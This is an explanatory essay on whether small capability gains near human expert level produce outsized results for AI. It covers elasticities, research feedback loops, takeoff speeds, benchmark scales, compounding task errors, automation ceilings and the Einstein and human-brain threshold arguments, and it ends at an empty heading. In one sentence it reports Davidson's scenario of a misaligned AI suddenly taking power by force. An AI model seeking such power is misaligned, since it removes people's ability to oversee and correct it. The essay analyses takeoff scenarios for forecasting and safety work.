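# If small gains in intelligence near expert level have large effects: what this would mean for AI passing human experts

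## The question, and the three relations it depends on

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that, around the level of the best human experts, a small gain in intelligence lets a mind achieve far more. If so, an AI system that had matched good professionals might need only a little more improvement to achieve far more than they do. How soon that improvement would come is a separate question from how much is needed.

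Chess is a familiar example of the effect. The Elo system rates players from their results against one another, and the gap between two players' ratings gives the share of points each can expect to score. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect about 76% of the points. If the same two people play eleven-game matches with no draws, the stronger one wins about 97 matches in 100, although the difference in skill is the same. Small advantages add up over the moves of a game, and again over the games of a match, so the match result makes the two players look further apart than they are.

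But the prize money does not improve the winner's next move. Similarly, if an AI system far outperformed every lawyer or chemist, its results might be spectacular, but they would not in themselves make the next system more capable. Work on AI itself is the exception, because it can make the next system more capable.

### Inputs, capability, results and the way back

Capability here means how well a system performs across tasks, on a stated scale. It comes from inputs: computing power ("compute"), data, and the effort of researchers who look for better algorithms. Inputs often have to multiply for capability to grow by equal steps. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) pointed to chess programs, where exponentially more compute seems to bring only linear gains in Elo rating. Better algorithms can also raise capability. By his figures, Deep Blue, which beat the world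 champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran 11.8 billion operations per second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. If the two ratings are comparable, Deep Rybka 3 would score about 95% of the points against Deep Blue with a fifth of the compute.

Capability in turn produces results. The returns to intelligence are how much more a system achieves in the world for a given gain in capability. A steep region is a range of capability in which a small gain produces an unusually large gain in results. The claim at issue is that a steep region lies in or just above the expert range, which runs from a median professional in a field to the best living one. The well-known argument that Einstein was only a little cleverer than his colleagues but achieved far more is about this relation between capability and results.

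The last relation is the research feedback, in which results in AI research raise the capability of later systems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model it as a loop in which human labour and AI capability together improve algorithms, and better algorithms and training compute raise AI capability. A separate function relates capability to economic output, and in their basic model the research loop does not pass through it.

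Steep returns to intelligence make the effects of rising capability arrive suddenly, but they do not by themselves make capability rise faster. Suppose a developer's systems gain ten points of capability every year, and that in drug design a system at 140 points is almost useless while one at 150 outdoes every pharmaceutical company. People in medicine would see a huge improvement within a single year, while the developer would measure the same ten-point gain as in any other year.

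Suppose instead that the steep region lies in AI research. The system at 150 then does research far better than the people who built it, and the next ten points may take only months. They may take longer if the remaining improvements are much harder to find, or if the work stalls for lack of something that better research cannot supply, such as compute for experiments.

Results outside AI research can still raise AI capability by bringing in money. A system that designs profitable drugs earns revenue, which buys compute. Cunningham and colleagues include this route in a fuller version of their model, though they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop through research. A steep region in drug design would therefore raise capability eventually, as profits paid for chips and new data centres.

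### Elasticity

Economists measure the strength of such links with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If a laboratory hires 10% more researchers and makes about 5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is about 0.5. If the elasticity stayed at 0.5, doubling the staff would produce 41% more discoveries. With an elasticity of 2, it would produce four times as many. If an output Y equals the input X raised to a power *a*, the elasticity is *a* everywhere, which is the slope of the line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Real relations seldom have a constant elasticity. It can rise over some ranges, and it can fall when another input runs short.

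Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. Suppose that a 1% gain in software efficiency (training needs about 1% less compute to reach the same capability) raises capability by 2%, and that 1% more capability adds 0.3% to effective research effort. A 1% gain in software efficiency then raises research effort by 0.6%. The return to research, r, completes the feedback loop. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The feedback strength is the product of the three elasticities, here 0.6r. If it is above 1, progress accelerates with no added compute or people.

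With r at 1, the feedback strength in this example is 0.6. A steep region in AI research that raised the 0.3 to 0.9 would raise the feedback strength to 1.8, while a steep region in chess or drug design would leave it at 0.6.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Takeoff speed is how fast AI moves from roughly human level to far above it. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. Capability takeoff is how fast the AI systems themselves improve. Davidson mainly measures this as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. Impact takeoff is how fast AI's effect on the world goes from significant to transformative. One of Davidson's measures of this is the number of years world economic growth takes to rise from 5% to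 20% a year.

AI's impact may lag behind its capability, because regulation, safety concerns or scarce equipment could keep advanced systems out of the economy for decades after they exist. In Davidson's extreme case, rules prevent almost all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned system suddenly takes power by force. Impact may instead outpace capability if adoption speeds up as systems improve.

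Steep returns to intelligence are another reason that AI's capability and its impact could grow at different speeds, even without delays in adoption. A system whose capability grows steadily can transform a field within a year if it passes through a range where small gains have large effects. A fast impact takeoff is therefore weak evidence of a fast capability takeoff. Economic growth is a late signal in any case, because dangerous capabilities might exist long before they show up in the statistics.

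### Steep on which scale?

Whether a relation is "steep" depends on how we measure capability. IQ is a poor measure here because it is a rank. Test-makers put people in order and convert that order into a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 44 scores above 130, and about one in 740 scores above 145. The extra 15 points reflect greater rarity and don't measure how much better that person is at solving problems. With about eight billion people alive, the ranks run out near 195, so a machine's "IQ of 300" would have no defined meaning.

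The nearest equivalent for AI systems is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. It estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only the gaps affect the fit, so the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The paper sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The published ECI is the same kind of score in different units.

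This kind of score is roughly linear in the logarithm of training compute. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.4 units on average, though the slope differed a good deal between generations. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that another summary measure of benchmark scores is also linear in the logarithm of compute within each family of models.

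A second common measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ho and colleagues compared time horizons from the evaluation organisation METR with their own capability scores and found that the horizon grows exponentially with the score. Their fitted formula, horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × score − 4.58), gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5. The 1.05-point rise in score between the two models therefore corresponds to a 48-fold rise in time horizon.

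An example with invented numbers illustrates how this affects the meaning of "steep". Five systems each have a score on an index like the ECI, a time horizon, and a number of useful jobs they complete per week.

| System | Index score | Time horizon (minutes) | Jobs per week | Extra jobs per added index point | Extra jobs per added minute of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 5 | – | – |
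| B | 110 | 4 | 20 | 1.5 | 5 |
| C | 120 | 16 | 80 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 130 | 64 | 320 | 24 | 5 |
| E | 140 | 256 | 1,280 | 96 | 5 |

A graph of jobs against the index is almost flat until it rises sharply between D and E, so an observer would report a steep region beginning at 130. If the same jobs are plotted against the time horizon, the points lie on a straight line. Both graphs are correct, because stretching the horizontal axis in the right way makes any rising curve straight.

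Some statements hold however the index is stretched. Suppose a law firm's output grows by the same amount with each index point, while output in AI research quadruples every ten points. No relabelling of the index can turn both curves into straight lines, so the contrast between the two fields is real. Statements about results per dollar, per year or per unit of compute also hold, because these quantities have their own units.

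Feedback strength also stays the same when capability is measured on a different scale, as Cunningham and colleagues note in passing. In the earlier example, 1% more software efficiency meant 2% more capability, and 1% more capability meant 0.3% more research effort. If we redefine capability as its own square, the 2% becomes 4% and the 0.3% becomes 0.15%, so the product is still 0.6. This is a good reason to argue about the loop as a whole, and to distrust any argument that rests on the returns to intelligence alone unless the measure of intelligence is specified.

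The point applies to one of the boldest recent claims of steep returns. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". The logarithm nearly fixes the scale for intelligence. If intelligence is log R, where R is resources, then value that grew exponentially with intelligence would be a fixed power of R, and value that grew super-exponentially would eventually outgrow every fixed power of R. This is a far stronger claim than that smarter systems are worth more, and because it relates value to spending, it could be tested without measuring intelligence.

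### Where the question comes from

The statistician I. J. Good described the underlying idea as early as 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that once a machine had the latent intelligence of a baby, a "further small percentage increase in cost" would reach "the baby Newton and better". People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a better one. The remark about cost is a claim about how inputs relate to capability, and the request for a better design is the research feedback.

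Later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

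Yudkowsky turned that certainty into an open problem about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a system's thinking improves when it puts the work it can already do into improving itself. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, whose output depended on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. At 1.0006, the output doubled every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died down. An AI that reinvests its own work might likewise stop improving, improve at something like the pace of the world economy, or improve explosively.

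Yudkowsky collected evidence from chess programs, human evolution, chip-making and scientific publishing, and found growth curves of quite different shapes. He treated them all as facts about a single function of many variables, rather than picking one as the precedent for AI, and proposed to look for what causes each curve's shape.

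## Why results might rise steeply near expert level, and whether the rise would continue

At least four causes could make results climb sharply around the level of the best human experts, and where the climb begins and ends would depend on the cause. First, errors compound over long tasks, so a system that makes slightly fewer errors can finish much longer ones. Second, a few tasks that AI cannot yet do may limit results on all the others. Third, unsolved problems tend to be slightly too hard for the people who have tried them. Fourth, the stronger side in a contest takes most of the prize.

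### Errors that compound over long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole. The chance of finishing is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. The length of task that the system finishes half the time is therefore

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

At 99% success per step, the system has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% that length rises to about 138 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points makes it ten times as long.

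Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short tasks can make AI progress look slower than it is. For the feasible length to grow from one step to two, four and eight, success per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84% and 92%. Later doublings need smaller gains. Going from 128 steps to 256 requires a rise from 99.46% to 99.73%. Scores on a test of single steps would therefore level off while the feasible length kept doubling.

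The formula contains no term for human ability. When errors are rare, n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length whether a system is far below expert level or far above it. Suppose also that success on a step follows the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, and that each unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Once errors are rare, each unit then cuts the error rate by a factor of about 2.7 and makes the feasible task about 2.7 times as long. Task length therefore grows exponentially with capability, and an exponential curve has no particular point at which it turns steep.

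Results could still rise steeply near expert level because of the length of ordinary jobs. People have divided work into projects that a good professional can finish, so many valuable jobs are roughly as long as expert reliability allows. Take a job of 500 steps, all of which must succeed. A system with 99% success per step finishes the job 0.7% of the time. With 99.5% success per step it finishes 8% of the time, with 99.9% it finishes 61% of the time, and with 99.99% it finishes 95% of the time. An employer would see the system go from useless to dependable over a narrow range of error rates. Beyond that range, further improvement adds little on this job and helps only with jobs longer than people usually attempt.

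METR's time horizon rises steeply at expert level, but only because it is measured in skilled people's working time. A system that matched experts on every task, however long, would have an infinite horizon. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* quotes the consequence that, if such systems ever arrive, the long-term trend in time horizons will turn out to have been faster than exponential. The horizon would rise steeply even if the system's underlying improvement was steady.

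### Do AI systems fail at a constant rate?

How much a lower error rate helps depends on whether the risk of failure stays the same throughout a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined METR's results for AI agents (systems that work through tasks on their own, using tools) on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

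Judged by eye, the resulting curves fitted the data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. But they overstated the agents' reliability on shorter tasks. With a constant rate, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third of the length it completes half the time. According to METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% lengths were between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% lengths.

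Human professionals did better on long tasks than they would with a constant failure rate. About half succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% still succeeded on tasks of twelve hours, where a constant failure rate would leave about 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but he halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when the rate should be squared.) People may be better at repairing their mistakes. Or the results may combine people of different ability, whose different half-lives would make the overall success rate fall more slowly on long tasks than a single half-life would.

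Sinha and colleagues studied why language models fail by giving them a task with almost nothing to work out. Each model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to five-letter words. At each turn it was given one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when it had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through fifteen turns without a mistake.

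The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the record of each model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show it.

In a further test, the researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude-4 Sonnet 432. If the error rate per word is constant, those results correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% success per word, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy corresponds to a fivefold difference in list length. This illustrates well how small errors compound, but it is a weak guide to real work, where an agent has many possible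 actions and can often undo a mistake.

Ord dropped the assumption that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A new analysis of METR's data had fitted curves with an extra number, k, for how this risk changes. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower, and rises if k is higher. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people. If an agent completes half of all ten-hour tasks, a constant risk would make it 99% reliable on tasks of about nine minutes, but a k of 0.6 would make it that reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. METR's own type of curve fits slightly better and gives a third answer, so Ord now calls such high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain".

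But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord had noted in 2025. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The overall success rate drops by 28% over the first hour of task length but by only 7% between ten hours and eleven, even though the failure rate for each kind of task stays constant. The drop is smaller because nearly all the successes at ten hours come from easy tasks, which had a low failure rate from the start.

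In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot distinguish these explanations, and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. If the risk of failure stays constant during a task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the risk were lower in the second hour, the single long run would succeed more often than the pair. METR's data showed no clear sign of a falling risk for any model, and suggested a rising risk for the five leading models in the older of two data releases.

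Zhao's result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, for instance that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In the newer release, it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. The apparent rise may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) measured accuracy during the run and found that it fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. Mittal tested older models on artificial tasks, so the findings are weak evidence about current models.

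The size of the compounding effect depends on which view is right. Halving the risk of failure throughout a task doubles the feasible length if the risk is constant, and multiplies it by 3.2 if k is 0.6. Under Zhao's median estimates for leading models, taken at face value, the feasible length grows by only 30% to 40%.

Developers can also reduce errors without a better model. If three copies of a model answer each step and the majority decides, an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%, provided the copies make mistakes independently. The longest feasible task then grows from 69 steps to about 2,300. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system with voting on each step completed a 20-disk puzzle of over a million steps without a mistake. But copies of one model often make the same mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from majority votes.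 Where voting works, whether a system reaches the steep region depends on how much checking the developer pays for as well as on how capable the model is.

### The last tasks that AI cannot do

Most work combines several kinds of task, and being very good at some does not make up for being slow at the rest. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task replaces another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the slow ones limit total output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this idea to AI research, with a fixed human staff L and AI that can do a share α of the tasks.

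Suppose a laboratory has ten equally important tasks, with one person on each. AI takes over five of them and can do unlimited amounts of that work. The five people it replaces join the others, so each remaining task has two people. When σ is 0.5, the tasks combine like the stages of a journey, whose times add up. Half of the stages now take no time and the other half take half as long, so the journey takes a quarter of the time and research goes four times as fast.

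The same two effects operate at any σ below 1: there are fewer slow tasks, and more people work on each. Putting the whole staff on the remaining share of tasks multiplies the effort on each by 1/(1−α). Having fewer slow tasks multiplies total output by a further (1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)). Together they give the most research that the human staff allows:

ceiling = L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61. At that value, going from 50% to 55% automated raises the ceiling 1.3-fold, while going from 90% to 95% raises it about 5.9-fold, because the human share of the tasks halves and the staff can concentrate on half as much work. Tadepalli considers values of σ from 0 to 0.83, and over that range going from 90% to 95% could raise the ceiling anywhere from twofold to about 59-fold.

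This is a ceiling, and actual output can be far below it, because the formula assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. A real laboratory has only as much as its computers can supply. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula for a limited supply, with σ at 0.61, to give research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

| Share of tasks automated | AI labour worth 10 times the human staff | AI labour worth 1,000 times the human staff | Unlimited AI labour (the ceiling) |
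|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 55% | 5.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 207 | 367 |
| 95% | 11.0 | 515 | 2,168 |

If AI labour is equivalent to ten times the human staff, going from 90% to 95% adds almost nothing to output, because people and AI together amount to eleven times the original workforce and already produce nearly all that such a workforce can at 90%. If AI labour is equivalent to a thousand times the staff, the same step raises output 2.5-fold. Output therefore rises steeply only when AI labour is already abundant and human work is the main constraint.

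This cause is connected to human level because the last tasks left to people are those on which AI compares worst with them, and taking over the last one means matching people at everything the work requires. The steep region therefore lies just below full parity. Each halving of the human share multiplies the ceiling by 5.9, whether the automated share goes from 50% to 75% or from 90% to 95%. AI may still take a long time to cross this region. If the last few tasks require far more capability than the earlier ones, the ceiling will rise slowly over the years, even though it rises steeply with the automated share.

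Once AI can do every task, human labour no longer limits output. Output then depends on how much AI labour there is, how good it is, and whatever else the work needs. Improving AI further beyond expert level on a task still helps, much as adding workers would, but it no longer frees people to work on the shrinking set of tasks that AI can't do. Tadepalli's model never reaches this stage and leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, so we can't use it to predict how research would go after full automation.

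### Problems just beyond the best solvers

The S-shaped curve for benchmark scores can also describe a solver's chance on a single problem. With capability c and difficulty d, its logistic form is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c−d))).

Each unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A solver that succeeds on a problem 5% of the time would succeed about 12.5% of the time after gaining one unit, and 51% of the time after gaining three. From a 95% success rate, another unit adds only three percentage points.

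This curve is steepest where capability is close to the problem's difficulty, which could be at any level. If problems vary widely in difficulty, their curves are steepest at different levels of capability, and the total number solved rises fairly smoothly. The total rises sharply at one level only if an unusually large number of problems are close to that level of difficulty.

Human effort can create such a backlog. In an old field like number theory, generations of able people have worked through the problems within their reach, so the open problems are mostly ones that the best of them could not solve. A system slightly worse than the best mathematician would find that people had already solved most of what it could do, while a slightly better system could solve a whole range of problems that had been too hard for everyone before it.

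The chance that a problem gets solved also depends on the number of attempts. If a thousand people each have an independent 5% chance of solving a problem, someone will almost certainly solve it, so the problems that stay open must be much harder than that. Suppose a thousand people have failed to solve a problem because each had only a 0.1% chance. A system no better than those people has a 63% chance of solving it in another thousand independent attempts. With one more unit of capability, its chance is 93%. A developer that can run many copies may therefore solve open problems with a system that doesn't surpass the best humans. But if every copy gets stuck at the same point, extra attempts achieve little, and the developer needs a more capable system.

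The first solver's advantage shrinks as it works through the backlog of open problems. Suppose, for simplicity, that a system solves everything up to its own level and nothing beyond. There are 100 open problems in each unit of difficulty above the best human, and ten new ones appear in each unit every year. A system one unit better than any human might solve 100 problems in its first year, but after that it would have only the ten new ones each year. A rival of equal capability that arrived a year later would find only ten problems to solve.

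If the system gained another unit of capability every year, it would be able to solve another 100 problems each time. The rate of results after the initial surge thus depends mainly on how fast capability is still rising. Solving problems can also add to the supply of solvable ones, because a new method often makes other hard problems easier or raises new questions. The size of the initial surge depends on how thoroughly people have already searched the field. In a young field with many easy problems left, a system would pass the best human without finding a large backlog of problems just above human level.

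If this argument is right, the best person in a field should gain more from being slightly ahead than the tenth best does, because only the best can solve problems that nobody else can. Researchers can test this using records of human output.

### Contests that reward relative skill

In a contest, other people's skill plays the part of difficulty. On the Elo scale, a player who leads an opponent by D points can expect to score

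1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means expected odds of about 10 to 1, or 91% of the points. This is the same logistic curve as before, with one unit of capability equal to 174 Elo points. The curve is steepest when the two sides are equal, and a second gain of 400 points raises the expected score only from 91% to 99%.

The steep region lies near expert level because the opponents in the most valuable contests are experts. A trading system slightly worse than the best human traders will tend to lose money to them, while a slightly better one will tend to win money from them. The same applies to lawsuits, elections, and attacks on well-defended computers. If the usual opponents were amateurs, the steep region would be at amateur level.

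When there are many rivals, the steepest rise in results can come well above their level. Suppose 100 entrants compete for one prize, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its odds against an ordinary entrant. An ordinary entrant among equals wins 1% of the time. An entrant 400 Elo points ahead of all the others wins 9% of the time, one 800 points ahead wins 50%, and one 1,200 points ahead wins 91%. An entrant that is only slightly better still usually loses, because each of the 99 others has some chance. In a crowded contest, the largest gains may therefore go to a system far ahead of the best human rather than to one that has just overtaken them.

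In a contest, unlike an unsolved problem, the opponents can improve. If every trader buys the same system, no one has a lead and each expects to win half of the encounters, although all of them may be trading far better than before. The prize need not grow either; a lawsuit still has only one winner when both sides have better lawyers. A temporary lead can still have permanent effects if the winner keeps the prize, as with a patent or control of a market.

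The table compares the four causes. A cause is "lasting" if results keep rising steeply as capability increases further, and "absolute" if results depend on a system's own capability rather than on its lead over others.

| Cause | Tied to human level? | Lasting or temporary? | Absolute or relative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding errors | Mostly not, though people have fitted the length of jobs to their own reliability | Lasting if ever longer tasks are worth doing; temporary for a job of fixed length | Absolute |
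| Last tasks that AI cannot do | Yes, just below full parity with people | Temporary: it ends when AI can do every task, or sooner if AI labour runs short | Absolute |
| Problems beyond the best solvers | Yes, where people have already solved most of the easier ones | Temporary, unless capability keeps rising or new problems refill the stock | Absolute, but the first to arrive gets most of the stock |
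| Contests | Only while the strongest rivals are human | Temporary: it fades as wins become near certain or rivals catch up | Relative |

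## The view that a small step past the best humans is enough

Compounding errors and backlogs of unsolved problems are reasons to expect a steep region near expert level, but the people most convinced that one exists tend to argue from examples. They point to Einstein, who achieved far more than physicists who seemed nearly as clever, and to our own species, whose ancestors' brains grew gradually until their descendants could fly to the moon. If either example carries over to AI, a system could go from expert level to far beyond it without doing any AI research.

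### The argument from Einstein

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous Towards Keeperhood, starts from Einstein's work in 1905. While working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in packets. He also explained Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid), introduced special relativity and derived E = mc² from it. Towards Keeperhood thinks these results probably outweigh the lifetime work of every other twentieth-century scientist except perhaps the mathematician John von Neumann.

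Einstein was also years ahead of his readers. His idea of light quanta explained the spectrum of light from hot bodies, which existing physics could not, but nearly all physicists rejected it because they thought the wave theory of light had been established a century earlier. Robert Millikan's experiments confirmed Einstein's predictions about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, yet Millikan insisted that the theory had no basis. The Nobel committee gave Einstein the 1921 prize for the law of the photoelectric effect and left light quanta out of the citation. Most of the doubts lasted until another experimental discovery in 1923.

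Towards Keeperhood argues that Einstein was somewhat better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections and at reasoning through long arguments without a mistake, and that he achieved far more. His brain had the same basic design as theirs and did not need three times as much training, so the difference must have come from small variations in the design. These variations are comparable to the hyperparameters that AI developers set before training, such as how fast a network learns. On this view, a small change in design can bring a large change in achievement. If AI is similar, capability could rise suddenly around genius level, and forecasts based on training compute would miss it.

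*Towards Keeperhood* also expects AI systems that improve AI to matter, possibly more. But Einstein did not become a genius by redesigning his own brain, so his case would be evidence for a jump even without AI improving AI.

The argument combines two claims. The design claim is that a small change in a mind's design can greatly increase its intelligence. The results claim is that, near the top of the human range, a small gain in intelligence greatly improves results. Einstein's case cannot fully support both, because nobody measured how much more intelligent he was than his colleagues. If he was only slightly more intelligent, the small difference in design had little effect on his intelligence, and the results claim is needed to explain his achievements. If he was vastly more intelligent, his achievements may have been proportional to his intelligence, and only the design claim is needed.

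For AI, the two claims predict different events. If the design claim is true, a developer that adjusts its training method might see test scores rise suddenly. For this case, Towards Keeperhood advises watching how fast performance improves during training and stopping for an audit if it improves unusually quickly. If only the results claim is true, scores would rise at their normal pace and would not trigger an audit, even though the finished system might achieve far more than the one before it.

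### Small changes in design

Towards Keeperhood illustrates how small the change might be by comparing two brains whose inborn settings are 5.4 and 6.4 standard deviations better than average. The step between them seems much smaller than a doubling of training compute, yet doubling the training compute of a current AI system might not improve its ability by as much as the gap between a great physics professor and an Einstein.

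But standard deviations measure rarity here, just as IQ points do. On a normal curve, about one person in 30 million is at least 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 13 billion is at least 6.4 above it. Their brains may hardly differ, but finding the rarer one takes about 430 times as many tries. Billions of people are born, which gives human reproduction that many tries. AI developers can test many settings on small models but can afford to train only a few of the largest models, so they are unlikely to find a one-in-13-billion design by chance.

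One commenter on the post offered a different explanation of Einstein's lead. Abstract physics did little to help our ancestors survive, so evolution never tuned human brains for it, even though small changes would have been enough. Einstein may have been one of the few people whose brains happened to be well tuned for it. AI developers already train their systems on mathematics, science and many other abstract tasks. If they have made most of the easy adjustments, there is no similar jump left for AI to make at Einstein's level. As support, the commenter cited savants, whose unusual brains give them extraordinary narrow skills. Von Neumann reportedly envied Einstein's physical intuition, while Einstein lacked von Neumann's mathematical skill, which suggests they were tuned in different directions.

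Towards Keeperhood had partly anticipated this in a footnote. It considers whether evolution held back human intelligence because, for instance, unusually reflective people had fewer children. Einstein would then have had fewer of these evolved limits than most people. The author called this plausible but was still surprised that Einstein was so far ahead of the next-best physicists, who presumably had few of these limits too.

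The tuning explanation also allows for unexpected jumps in capability. As another commenter pointed out, somebody could tune an ordinary AI system for a task that nobody had thought of, or invent a better way of tuning in general. Capability would then jump in one field or several, but at whatever level the system had already reached, which need not be near genius.

### Brains and thresholds

Yudkowsky made a related argument from the evolution of our ancestors. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from the earlier, more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, so if each further gain in intelligence had needed exponentially more selection, the later step should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky calls this version "incredibly oversimplified" but thinks a fuller analysis supports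 roughly the same conclusion.

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size had been enough. But he also takes the growth in size as evidence against strongly diminishing returns on extra thinking. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking had little value, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for other things, such as the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable.

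This argument measures value by the number of surviving offspring. Yudkowsky himself describes human brains as mostly adapted to understanding and outwitting other people. In such a contest, extra intelligence can keep providing an advantage as long as rivals keep improving, even if it adds little to people's ability to deal with the natural world. The brain's growth is therefore better evidence that evolution could keep improving intelligence than that each improvement had large effects on the world.

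Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for sudden effects more directly in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They again use the comparison with a nuclear reaction, where a little more of the same uranium can turn a reaction that would have died out into a runaway one. Human and chimpanzee brains likewise have the same main parts, and humans have no special module for engineering. Human brains differ in some of their wiring, have a more developed prefrontal cortex and are three to four times larger, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that at least one threshold probably lies between the two species and that AI could cross one too.

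Proponents of this view do not claim to know where the threshold is. An AI system might need to be only three or four times larger to cross it, or it might need a new architecture and a decade of research. So far, increasing size alone has not reliably produced such a jump. By the supplement's figures, AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That equals five or six successive increases of the size that separates human brains from chimpanzee brains. The models improved enormously, but not every increase produced a gap like the one between the two species.

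Culture is the main rival explanation for human achievements. According to *Limits to Learning*, another forum essay, genes and culture changed together. Cooking reduced the need for strong jaws and a long gut, and a longer childhood gave people more time to learn from their elders, so each generation depended more on what earlier ones had learned. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. If individual intelligence had been enough to get to the moon, they could have gone much sooner. The threshold may therefore have been the ability to pass on knowledge reliably, after which achievements kept growing while brains stayed about the same.

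AI systems already have that knowledge, because developers train them on the written record. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may therefore not be thresholds for AI. They suggest that AI may lack something else, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and could improve abruptly once developers supply it. This is possible, but such a threshold would depend on how the AI is designed, so AI could cross it at any level of ability. The comparison with chimpanzees gives no reason to expect a threshold just above the best human experts.

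### Why Einstein's lead may mislead

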